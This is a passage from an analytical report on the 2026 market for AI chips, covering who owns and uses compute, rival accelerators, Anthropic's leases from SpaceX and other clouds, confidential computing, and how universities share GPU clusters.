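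Sellers expect the shortage to last. The chief revenue officer of Nebius said in October that customers would take all the capacity opening in 2027, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the world has built far too little. Both have an interest in saying so, but the memory shortage supports their view, because it will last through much of 2027 even if everything else improves. Credit could also slow a fall in rents once it begins. Lower rents make chips worth less as collateral, so neoclouds would borrow less and buy fewer chips, and fewer would reach the rental market a year later.

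## Who gets the new chips, and do rival designs widen the choice?

Rental prices matter most to companies that can't buy directly from chipmakers. The largest buyers order a new generation months before it ships. Epoch AI estimates that five of them, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

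### Who owns the chips

Google owns the most AI computing power, about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). No owner publishes a full inventory, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each model the makers have sold, mostly from their revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers.

Epoch AI bases its estimates of who gets Nvidia's chips on the company's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half using analysts' estimates, which for 2024 gave Microsoft 21% of data-centre revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. It then compares the results with each company's capital spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of its capital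 spending in a year when AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

Adjustments like that make the five-company total more reliable than the ranking of those companies. In April 2026, Epoch AI also corrected an error involving Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about 5%.

The five companies bought a little over 55% of Nvidia's data-centre products in 2025. Much of the gap between that figure and 71% comes from chips they designed themselves, because Epoch AI counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium as Amazon's. TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e. This rule made sense while neither company sold its chips, but Epoch AI plans to revisit it now that Google sells TPUs.

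All these shares are based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI considers a better measure for training than for generating text. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity to run AI agents but only 50% of its peak speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Ranking companies by their capacity to run agents would therefore move those with many Blackwell chips up, and probably Google down.

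### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates chip use separately from ownership. Its latest estimates came out in September 2026 and cover the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use, million H100e | 90% range | Main chips | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Nvidia | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
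| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | TPU | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Nvidia | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Nvidia | SpaceXAI |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) implies about 945 H100e per megawatt for a mix of Nvidia chips like OpenAI's, so 1.9 gigawatts would support about 1.8 million H100e, close to the published estimate. A separate calculation from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 gives 1.64 million.

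The figure for Anthropic is based on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's guess may be wrong, and this one doesn't quite match reported spending. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, but is estimated to have had 68% as much compute. Trainiums and TPUs may have cost Anthropic less, or much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year.

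The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, roughly 16 million of those were running, and the five developers had 38% of that. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the developers had just over half. Epoch AI concludes that they probably had less than half. The rest was used for work such as choosing the advertisements and posts that people see on social networks, generating images and video, and running smaller developers' models.

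Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing faster than the world's supply of new computing capacity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

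In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. They reach 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five. By then they couldn't grow much faster than chip production. Smaller developers would be affected earlier, because the leaders' rising share leaves a smaller share for everyone else even while the total grows.

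### How a new generation reaches its buyers

A chipmaker has to reserve factory capacity, memory and packaging long before delivery, so it favours customers who commit early and in bulk. By August 2024 Google had ordered 400,000 Blackwell GB200s, worth about $15 billion, months before Blackwell shipped in volume around the end of that year. By January 2025 Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Some of those orders were later cancelled or delayed because the racks overheated.

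Orders now extend much further ahead. Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?* reports an estimate by Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows chip suppliers in Taiwan, that Nvidia and most other accelerator makers can see their orders until some point between late 2027 and mid-2028, and Google until 2029. Some of that output may still be unsold, but a company that starts negotiating in December 2026 is mostly bidding for what earlier buyers left.

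AI companies use multi-year contracts to reserve chips in advance. Before listing its shares, Anthropic disclosed five-year equipment leases worth $161 billion with Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs and arranges their manufacture, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026) reports that Anthropic also has an option to buy up to $150 billion of TPUs between 2028 and 2031. An option is especially valuable in a shortage because it reserves supply without an obligation to buy.

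Someone also has to pay for the chips during the months it takes to make them. A supplier that asks for prepayment passes this cost to the buyer, which favours companies with cash or good credit. Google instead bears the cost for TPU systems, building stock against signed contracts and collecting payment on delivery, according to Trading Center's *Google, Kuo segnala un taglio del 20% ai TPU Broadcom* (2026).

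The chips cost so much that even the leading customers need to borrow. Broadcom's chief executive personally approached three banks and the investment firm Blackstone to help finance a $63 billion chip sale to Anthropic, The Daily Upside reports. The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and all except Microsoft now spend more than their operations bring in, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

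The big cloud companies were among the first to run Nvidia's Rubin racks. At Morgan Stanley's estimated price per rack, the first $20 billion of Rubin sales would be about 2,500 racks, or 185,000 GPUs. That is roughly 1.6 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. But Rubin accounted for only about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, so most customers were still receiving older products.

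Smaller customers will wait longer. The neocloud CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks, so most racks from Rubin's first quarter should be running by early 2027. Cloud companies will probably rent them to large customers on long contracts first. S&P's new daily price assessments cover nothing newer than the B300, which suggests that Rubins have hardly any open rental market yet. Small companies are unlikely to be able to rent Rubins on demand until well into 2027.

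### What the rivals offer

A developer that can't get Rubins could in principle use someone else's accelerator. The table summarises the main alternatives.

| Chip | Who can get it | Frontier training so far | Software change from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Google Cloud renters and, more recently, outside buyers | Google's Gemini models | once a rewrite in Google's JAX, now less |
| Amazon Trainium | renters on Amazon's cloud | very probably Anthropic's Claude models | Amazon's own compiler and tools |
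| AMD MI455X, sold in Helios racks | any buyer, and renters at some clouds | no well-known case | PyTorch runs on AMD's software, but custom Nvidia code needs converting |
| Chips designed by OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft | mainly the designers themselves | no well-known case | each designer writes its own |

Google is the strongest of these competitors and has begun selling TPUs for use in other companies' data centres. The Straits Times names Apple, Meta, Oracle and the trading firm Jump Trading as customers. Oracle's cloud customers will be able to rent TPUs from 2027. Bloomberg Intelligence expects Google's outside sales, including related hardware and software, to grow from about $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion in 2028.

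TPU production is also rising quickly. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, and that their combined speed equaled that of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total. Measured by peak speed, that is more than the rough figure for Rubin's first quarter.

Nearly all of this supply is committed before it leaves the factory. Google told investors in October that every TPU it had available was already under contract. Kuo estimates that OpenAI will want about 12 million TPUs over 2028 and 2029 and Anthropic about 14 million, while total shipments in those years will be 30 to 33 million. Together, the two would take about four-fifths of shipments or more. According to 聯合新聞網's *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠*, Kuo also expects Google, which competes with both companies,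 to build its own capacity mainly with ninth-generation TPUs from 2028 and to supply OpenAI and Anthropic mainly with the older eighth generation.

Kuo's figures are one analyst's estimates, based on the supply chain, and orders can change. In November he reported that Google had cut its 2027 order for the TPU 8i, its chip for generating text, by about a million, or 20%, in favour of the training chip. Google hasn't confirmed this.

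Any cloud customer can use Amazon's Trainium chips, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was probably using more than half of the Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of them by early 2026, about 700,000 on a single campus in Indiana that it built for Anthropic. Trainium2 made up roughly half of Anthropic's computing capacity, and Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. It is very likely that some of that training ran on Trainium, though outsiders can't tell how much.

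AMD is the only large rival that neither runs a major cloud nor trains frontier models, so it doesn't compete with its own customers. Its chips have still gone mostly to the same companies. Epoch AI relies on 2024 estimates that attribute most of AMD's AI chip sales to Meta and Microsoft, and says applying them to 2025 adds uncertainty. The large memory of AMD's Helios racks should suit very large models, but the racks are so new that developers using them for a frontier run will have few examples to learn from.

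OpenAI is also working with Broadcom on its own chip, called Jalapeno. Broadcom says production of OpenAI's and Meta's designs is increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Microsoft's and Meta's chips have so far come out in far smaller numbers than Google's or Amazon's. Companies often build such chips for a narrow set of tasks, especially generating text, so the chips do more to free Nvidia GPUs for training than to replace the GPUs used for it. Nobody else can buy these chips, so they affect everyone else only indirectly.

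### The cost of leaving CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which runs each operation with routines that Nvidia's engineers have spent years tuning. Frontier developers also write their own routines where the standard ones are slow, and code that splits the model across thousands of chips.

To use another maker's chip, a developer has to replace the Nvidia-specific code, tune the new code and check that training behaves the same way. A small numerical difference that does no harm in a short test may spoil a run that lasts months. Moving to TPUs usually also meant rewriting the model in JAX, Google's own framework.

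Google is trying to remove that step with TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch programs run on TPUs directly. Meta now uses it to serve AI models to its users, mostly without rewriting them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (2026). Google has also announced an open-source TorchTPU version of vLLM, a popular program for running models. This is good evidence that TorchTPU works for inference, but inference needs much less custom code than a frontier training run. Jump Trading's experience with training is more mixed. It tested TPUs for several years before signing a larger contract and now trains trading models on thousands of them, but still does most of its training on Nvidia chips.

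The cost of switching is largely fixed, while the savings grow with the number of chips. Suppose 20 engineers need a year to move a developer's training code to TPUs, at $500,000 each, and TPUs cost 30% less than Nvidia's GPUs for the same work, close to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate. The developer would recover the $10 million once it moved about $33 million of chip spending. MiniMax, the Chinese developer that spent $141 million on research compute in a year, would save far more than it spent on switching. A start-up with a budget of $5 million would save $1.5 million on chips but lose $8.5 million overall.

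If TorchTPU cut the engineering cost to $1 million, the start-up would come out slightly ahead. Better software therefore helps small developers most, provided they can find TPUs to rent. Nvidia still has another advantage, because most researchers learn on its chips and publish code for them. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts mentions of chips in AI papers, concludes that Nvidia's challengers are gaining ground but not displacing it.

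### More sellers, the same factories

Rival chips help buyers even if they stay with Nvidia. SemiAnalysis argues that customers gain from TPUs before using any, presumably because Nvidia has to offer better terms to a customer that could leave. Anthropic's growth is stronger evidence that rival chips help buyers. It reached the frontier using mainly Trainiums and TPUs, and would have had to outbid OpenAI for the same GPUs if Nvidia had been the only supplier. Kuo thinks uncertainty after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive is now helping Google negotiate long contracts, which buyers could hardly consider if TPUs weren't a credible alternative.

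CoreWeave and Nebius, two newer sellers of computing time, are among the fastest-growing cloud providers, according to ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026). But Amazon, Microsoft and Google still hold 61% of the cloud market, and Amazon and Google now also design the main alternatives to Nvidia's chips. A developer that leaves Nvidia for Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs often becomes more dependent on its cloud provider, because it can't easily move its code to another one. Oracle's plan to rent out TPUs would reduce that dependence a little. Google also has a reported stake of about 9.9% in Anthropic, which is its customer and competes with its Gemini models.

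Rival designs don't automatically increase the supply of chips. Google faces the same shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity as Nvidia. If memory makers can fill only so many orders, each extra TPU uses memory that could have gone into a GPU. Competition then affects who gets chips and how much profit the designer keeps, but barely changes the total number made. Custom chips also share suppliers. Broadcom works on designs for Google, OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic accounts for about half of the 32 gigawatts of computing equipment that Broadcom expects to sell by early 2028.

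A rival can add supply if it brings a new factory into use. Kuo says that Google's ninth-generation TPUs will use an advanced packaging process from Intel, which would ease the pressure on TSMC's packaging lines. He expects output to be limited at first and eighth-generation chips to make up most shipments until 2029. Intel's packaging wouldn't add high-bandwidth memory, so the memory shortage would still limit how many TPUs Google could make.

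For now, rival designs widen the choice mostly for companies that can sign contracts worth billions of dollars. Smaller developers can rent TPUs or Trainiums if any are free, but the biggest customers have claimed most of them. Smaller developers may benefit later if OpenAI and Anthropic do take 26 million TPUs in 2028 and 2029 and buy fewer Nvidia GPUs as a result. That would leave more GPUs to rent, unless the TPUs were made with memory and factory space that would otherwise have gone to GPUs.

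## What happens when AI companies rent hardware from one another?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, much of it from companies with competing models. Google's Gemini competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and Microsoft and Amazon develop models too. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft at first, but it signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026 Anthropic rented a whole data centre from SpaceX, whose AI division had built it to train Grok, a competitor to Claude.

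### Why rivals make these deals

In spring 2026 Anthropic needed chips within weeks, but a large data centre takes years to build. It was so short of capacity that it limited paying customers' use of Claude, especially at busy times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Renting machines that a competitor already had running could add capacity sooner than building.

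Companies that rent hardware to a rival earn revenue from it, and refusing wouldn't hold the rival back much if another cloud company would rent to it instead. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, Epoch AI reports. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic and resell its models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so they profit when Claude does well, even at the expense of their own models.

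The table lists the main commitments in the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. The figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal summary.

| Landlord | Anthropic's commitment | Landlord's own models | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Grok | into 2029, but either side can leave early |
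| Google | $111 billion | Gemini | owed even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | Nova | to April 2036, owed regardless of use |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | none competing | to 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | MAI | owed regardless of use |

Anthropic's income depends on how much its customers use Claude, while most of these bills are fixed. Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The SpaceX commitment is the largest in the table but also the easiest to get out of.

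### The price of the SpaceX leases

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and its prospectus gave the first terms of its computing deal with Anthropic. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The fee would be lower in May and June, while the chips came online. After three months, either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would pay nearly $45 billion over the full term, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

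Google signed a separate lease for about 110,000 GPUs. It paid a reduced fee through September and $920 million a month from October, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. That lease runs to June 2029. There are about 730 hours in a month, so the hourly price of a GPU is:

- For Anthropic, $1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) = about $5.30.
- For Google, $920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) = about $11.50.

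Google pays more than twice as much per GPU than Anthropic, probably because it gets newer ones. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 GPUs, including H100s, H200s and some Blackwells, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. If the other roughly 105,000 GPUs in Anthropic's first lease were Blackwells at Google's price, they would cost about $880 million a month. That would leave $370 million for Colossus 1, or $2.30 per GPU-hour, which is close to the $2.35 that one-year H100 contracts cost in March. The two leases may well have been priced on the same basis.

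Anthropic and SpaceX then enlarged their deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compares the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. There were now two agreements. Neither side could give notice on one until January 2027, or on the other until March 2027.

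Anthropic didn't disclose how many GPUs the higher fee covers. At Google's price, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 Blackwells. According to Tesla Mag, SpaceX's prospectus included plans for at least 220,000 more GB300s at Colossus 2, but neither company has said Anthropic is getting those chips.

The headline figure of $120.5 billion overstates Anthropic's firm commitment. If the company gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, both would terminate by the end of June 2027, and it would owe at most $22 billion from December onwards.

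### What the leases did for SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including $1.6 billion from new cloud agreements, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). SpaceX put the contracted sales from those agreements at $14.1 billion. The first Anthropic lease and the Google lease would bring in about $75 billion if both ran to 2029, so the $14.1 billion probably covers only the months that customers couldn't cancel.

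In the third quarter the division's revenue rose to $7.56 billion, more than half of SpaceX's total. That figure also includes revenue from Grok and Cursor, which SpaceX bought that summer. The division made an operating profit of $431 million and invested $16.4 billion, mostly in Colossus 2.

An unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter sales, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. The amount is consistent with that report because it averages $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June and December rates.

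Relying so heavily on one customer is risky for a company renting out hardware. In late May the US financial regulator, the SEC, asked why SpaceX hadn't filed the Anthropic contracts in full, as companies must when their business depends substantially on a contract. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers answered on 1 June that either side could end the contracts on 90 days' notice and that other customers would quickly take the capacity. Elon Musk had said on 28 May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

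### Why Colossus 1 was available

SpaceX described the first deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a less flattering reason found by Bloomberg. SpaceX had tried to link Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away to train one model across all three, but ran into delays on the connection, ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip generations.

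Chips in a training run have to wait for the slowest one at every step. If engineers give an H100 and a Blackwell the same amount of 16-bit work, the Blackwell sits idle 60% of the time. They can give the Blackwell more work, but then they have to tune the split, and often retune it when the model changes.

Distance was probably a smaller problem than the old network equipment and mismatched chips, although outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Light takes only about 80 microseconds to cover 10 miles of optical fibre, which matters little if the sites exchange data once every few seconds.

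The Information reported that SpaceX was getting only about 11% of peak speed from its Colossus chips, compared with about 40% at rival laboratories, according to Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*. At 11%, 220,000 GPUs do about as much work as 60,000 at 40%. The reported figure may include experiments and idle periods, so it doesn't necessarily show how efficiently a large training run used the chips.

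Anthropic could use the same chips more easily because it wanted them mainly for serving customers. Each server or small group of servers can run its own copy of a model, so an H100 in one room doesn't slow down a Blackwell in another. Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool, Claude Code, and dropped its peak-time restrictions, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Colossus 1 can still help Anthropic train models indirectly, because serving customers there frees capacity on the Trainiums and TPUs that Anthropic rents elsewhere.

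### What became of Grok

SpaceX had less use for the capacity because Grok was losing popularity. Monthly downloads of the app fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April, according to Bug, though a controversy over sexualised images had inflated the January figure. Daily users fell much less, from 13.9 million to 12.2 million.

SpaceX kept training its own models but moved the work to Colossus 2, where the chips are more uniform. It said in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 there. It also told investors that it had enough capacity for both its models and its customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*.

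But the rents made SpaceX's own projects look expensive. At Google's price, a month of training on 100,000 Blackwells would cost SpaceX more than $800 million in lost rent. Musk has told engineers to put revenue per GPU ahead of benchmark results, Sen reports. The New York Times found that SpaceX had stopped or shrunk several AI projects since autumn began, according to Tesla Mag. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Grok Imagine, the image and video generator, was among them and that Musk warned staff they could be fired for wasting GPUs.

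Having plenty of chips can therefore cause a company to fall behind as a model developer, because when rents are high enough, it earns more by renting chips to a stronger rival than by competing with it, at least while the shortage lasts. The rental income could also pay for a comeback, since SpaceX hopes to have around 13 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, up from 1.7 gigawatts in September 2026.

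### Will Anthropic stay?

In November, Anthropic executives told financial analysts that the SpaceX agreements wouldn't continue past the second quarter of 2027, according to IT之家. That is about the earliest Anthropic could leave both agreements. But on 18 November, Musk told a New York Times conference that Anthropic had said it was extremely likely to keep renting and would most probably want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. That would be nearly six times SpaceX's entire capacity in September, and Anthropic has announced no such order.

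A week later, SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wasn't renewing its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was already offering to others for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. The offer is better evidence of this than either side's statements, because SpaceX would be unlikely to look for new tenants if it expected Anthropic to stay.

It doesn't settle the larger question, though. At $5 an hour, the 50,000 chips would bring in about $180 million a month, or 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay each month from December. Anthropic could give up its older chips and still want many more new ones. Both sides also had reasons to say what they did. Anthropic was about to sell shares and may have wanted a better price from SpaceX, while Musk faced shareholders worried about losing SpaceX's largest customer.

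### What a tenant risks

The most obvious danger for the renter is losing the chips. In July Musk promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026), but SpaceX's contract lets it end the agreements for any reason once the initial periods are over. In a shortage, ninety days is very little time to replace several hundred thousand GPUs.

A landlord can also continue a lease but put its own work first. SpaceX acknowledged in its prospectus that it has to balance customers' needs against its own, such as training Grok 5. Anthropic told investors that cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing or access to computing capacity. Google could do this openly by keeping its newest TPUs for itself, as Kuo expects it to do from 2028.

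The third risk is that the landlord accesses and copies the tenant's models or data. Tesla Mag reports that Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under its contract with SpaceX, but ownership doesn't physically prevent copying. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up about 1 TB, which a 100-gigabit-per-second network link can transfer in 80 seconds. There is no public evidence that a landlord has copied a tenant's frontier model this way, and one that did would risk a ruinous lawsuit and the loss of its other customers.

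### How confidential computing works

Companies routinely encrypt files on disks and data crossing a network. But a chip can't do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so whoever controls a server can normally read its memory while a job is running. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that prevents this.

1. *Encrypted memory.* The tenant's program runs in an isolated virtual machine, a software-defined computer inside the real one. The processor encrypts everything that this machine writes to memory, using a key that never leaves the chip. The landlord can still switch the machine off, but sees only scrambled data if it reads the memory. An H100 handles its own memory differently. It doesn't encrypt HBM, which sits inside the same package, but blocks outside access to it and encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor.
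2. *Attestation.* The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. At start-up, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it, together with a random number that the tenant has just sent. The tenant checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against versions it trusts. The random number stops the landlord from reusing an old report from an honest machine.
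3. *Release of keys.* The model's parameters stay encrypted on the landlord's disks until the tenant has checked both the processor and the GPU. The tenant's own server then sends the decryption key in a form that only the virtual machine can open. If the landlord has changed the software, the fingerprint is wrong and the tenant doesn't send the key.

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100. Blackwell also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs, and Nvidia says Rubin protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

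How much confidential computing slows a GPU depends on how much data moves in and out of it. In a 2024 test on H100s, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, found that most language-model queries ran less than 7% slower. Large models and long texts barely slowed down, because the GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed and only its traffic with the main processor slows. But Nvidia measured that traffic at only about 4 GB/s on early H100 systems, compared with a normal network speed of 50 GB/s per GPU. Training across many servers needs far more communication than answering a query, so the 7% figure is a poor guide to the slowdown in a frontier run.

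The tenant also has to trust the chipmaker instead of the landlord. For Anthropic at Colossus, that would mean trusting Nvidia, a clear improvement because Nvidia's main business is selling chips. The change helps less with the TPU 8tx, Google's system for confidential computing, because a laboratory that rents TPUs in Google's data centres has to trust Google as landlord, chipmaker and competitor. According to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), nearly 100 customers now use TPUs, including frontier laboratories. Confidential computing protects such a laboratory against a dishonest employee or a hacker, but much less against Google itself.

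Physical access is the most serious known weakness. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to record traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret signing keys from Intel's protected processors and showed that an attacker could use them to fake the checks for Nvidia's GPUs too, so that a tenant would send its decryption key to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD say that their protections don't cover physical attacks like this one. A landlord has the access needed for such an attack because the servers are in its own building.

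Even with perfect encryption, the company renting out the chips can see how many a tenant uses, when the chips' power draw rises and how much data they exchange. From this it could probably work out when a large training run started and roughly how big it was. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has said publicly whether Anthropic uses confidential computing at Colossus.

### What the rent buys

Google's lease shows how much a company will pay for chips that are already installed and running. A Blackwell GB300 rack costs about $4 million, so 110,000 GPUs would cost roughly $6 billion, or $7.5 billion with the network. Google's rent will exceed that after about eight months, and by June 2029 it will have paid around $30 billion without owning any of the hardware. The rent also covers the building, electricity and upkeep, but these cost far less than the difference.

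Anthropic has shown that a developer can train frontier models on rented hardware. It has protected itself mainly by renting from many companies. If SpaceX ended its leases, Anthropic would have to ration Claude again, but it could continue training on Amazon's Trainiums and Google's TPUs. A smaller developer often has a single cloud provider and code written for one kind of chip, so losing that provider could stop its training altogether.

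## How do universities, small firms and governments share machines?

Anthropic and Google rent chips by the hundred thousand, but most people who use AI chips need far fewer. A student may need half a chip for an evening, and a laboratory a few dozen for a month. Russell Wald of Stanford HAI said in Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) that even the best-resourced universities typically have only a few hundred advanced GPUs. Small users therefore share machines, using software to divide the chips and rules to decide who gets time on them.

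### Splitting a chip and queuing for a cluster

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, released with the A100 in 2020, splits one chip into as many as seven instances. Each instance has its own arithmetic units, memory and memory bandwidth, so a program in one can't read another's data, take its memory or crash it. Splitting wastes some of the chip. Seven of the smallest instances on an H100 use only 70 of its 80 GB, and on an A100 about a tenth of the arithmetic units also go unused. The operator fixes the sizes in advance, and a program that outgrows its instance fails even if the one beside it is empty. Splitting suits steady, light jobs, such as running a small model for a few users.

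With time-slicing, a chip runs one program for a few milliseconds and then switches to the next. Each program gets all the arithmetic units during its turn, but has no memory reserved for it. Three programs that need 30 GB each won't fit on an H100, and a faulty program can crash the others. Speed also depends on how busy the other users are. Time-slicing is fine for people who write code and run short tests, because their chip would otherwise sit idle while they type.

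A scheduler, such as the Slurm program used on many university supercomputers, divides a cluster among its users. Users request a number of chips for a set time, and the scheduler starts each job when enough chips are free. A job normally has its chips to itself and shares only the network and storage, so this method suits jobs of any size, from one chip to the whole cluster.

On a shared machine, both people and chips have to wait. A training job that needs 512 chips can't start with 300, so the scheduler has to keep free chips idle until enough earlier jobs finish. If those jobs finish at evenly spaced times over a day, the chips wait 12 hours on average. That is under 4% of the running time of a two-week job, but half that of a one-day job. Schedulers reduce the idle time by running short jobs on the waiting chips, which works only if users estimate their running times honestly.

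### How busy shared clusters are

Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, matched 75 days of scheduler records with GPU readings from a cluster shared by many teams at Microsoft. The records covered about 96,000 jobs. GPUs assigned to a job were busy only about 52% of the time. For jobs on 16 GPUs, which had to exchange data between servers, the figure was about 40%. A GPU counted as busy if any part of it was working, so the share of peak speed was lower.

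*MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) analyzes two months of records from an Alibaba cluster with more than 6,000 GPUs and 1,300 users. Users requested half a GPU for the median task, which used about 4% of one. Alibaba lets tasks share GPUs, and the paper calculates that the cluster would otherwise have needed about twice as many.

Both clusters belonged to companies and ran older chips and smaller models than are common now, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a university in 2026. But universities also have plenty of small jobs. The slides *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) include a sample request for a course in which 150 students each need half an A100 for 20 hours. That takes 3,000 GPU-hours if each student gets a whole chip, and 1,500 if each chip is split between two students.

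Splitting chips doesn't help a frontier run, which already fills every chip it gets. Dividing the 100,000 H100s of the 29-day run into 700,000 instances would add no computing capacity and would cut the fast links between chips that the run depends on. A frontier developer needs exclusive use of a shared cluster.

### The American and British schemes

The National Science Foundation (NSF) started the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It matches researchers with time on existing academic and government computers, and with cloud time and software that companies donate. It has no central machine. Researchers and teachers at American universities and non-profits can apply, and some companies may qualify. Applicants send a proposal of up to three pages and hear back within three months. Those who receive time must use it within a year and publish the results.

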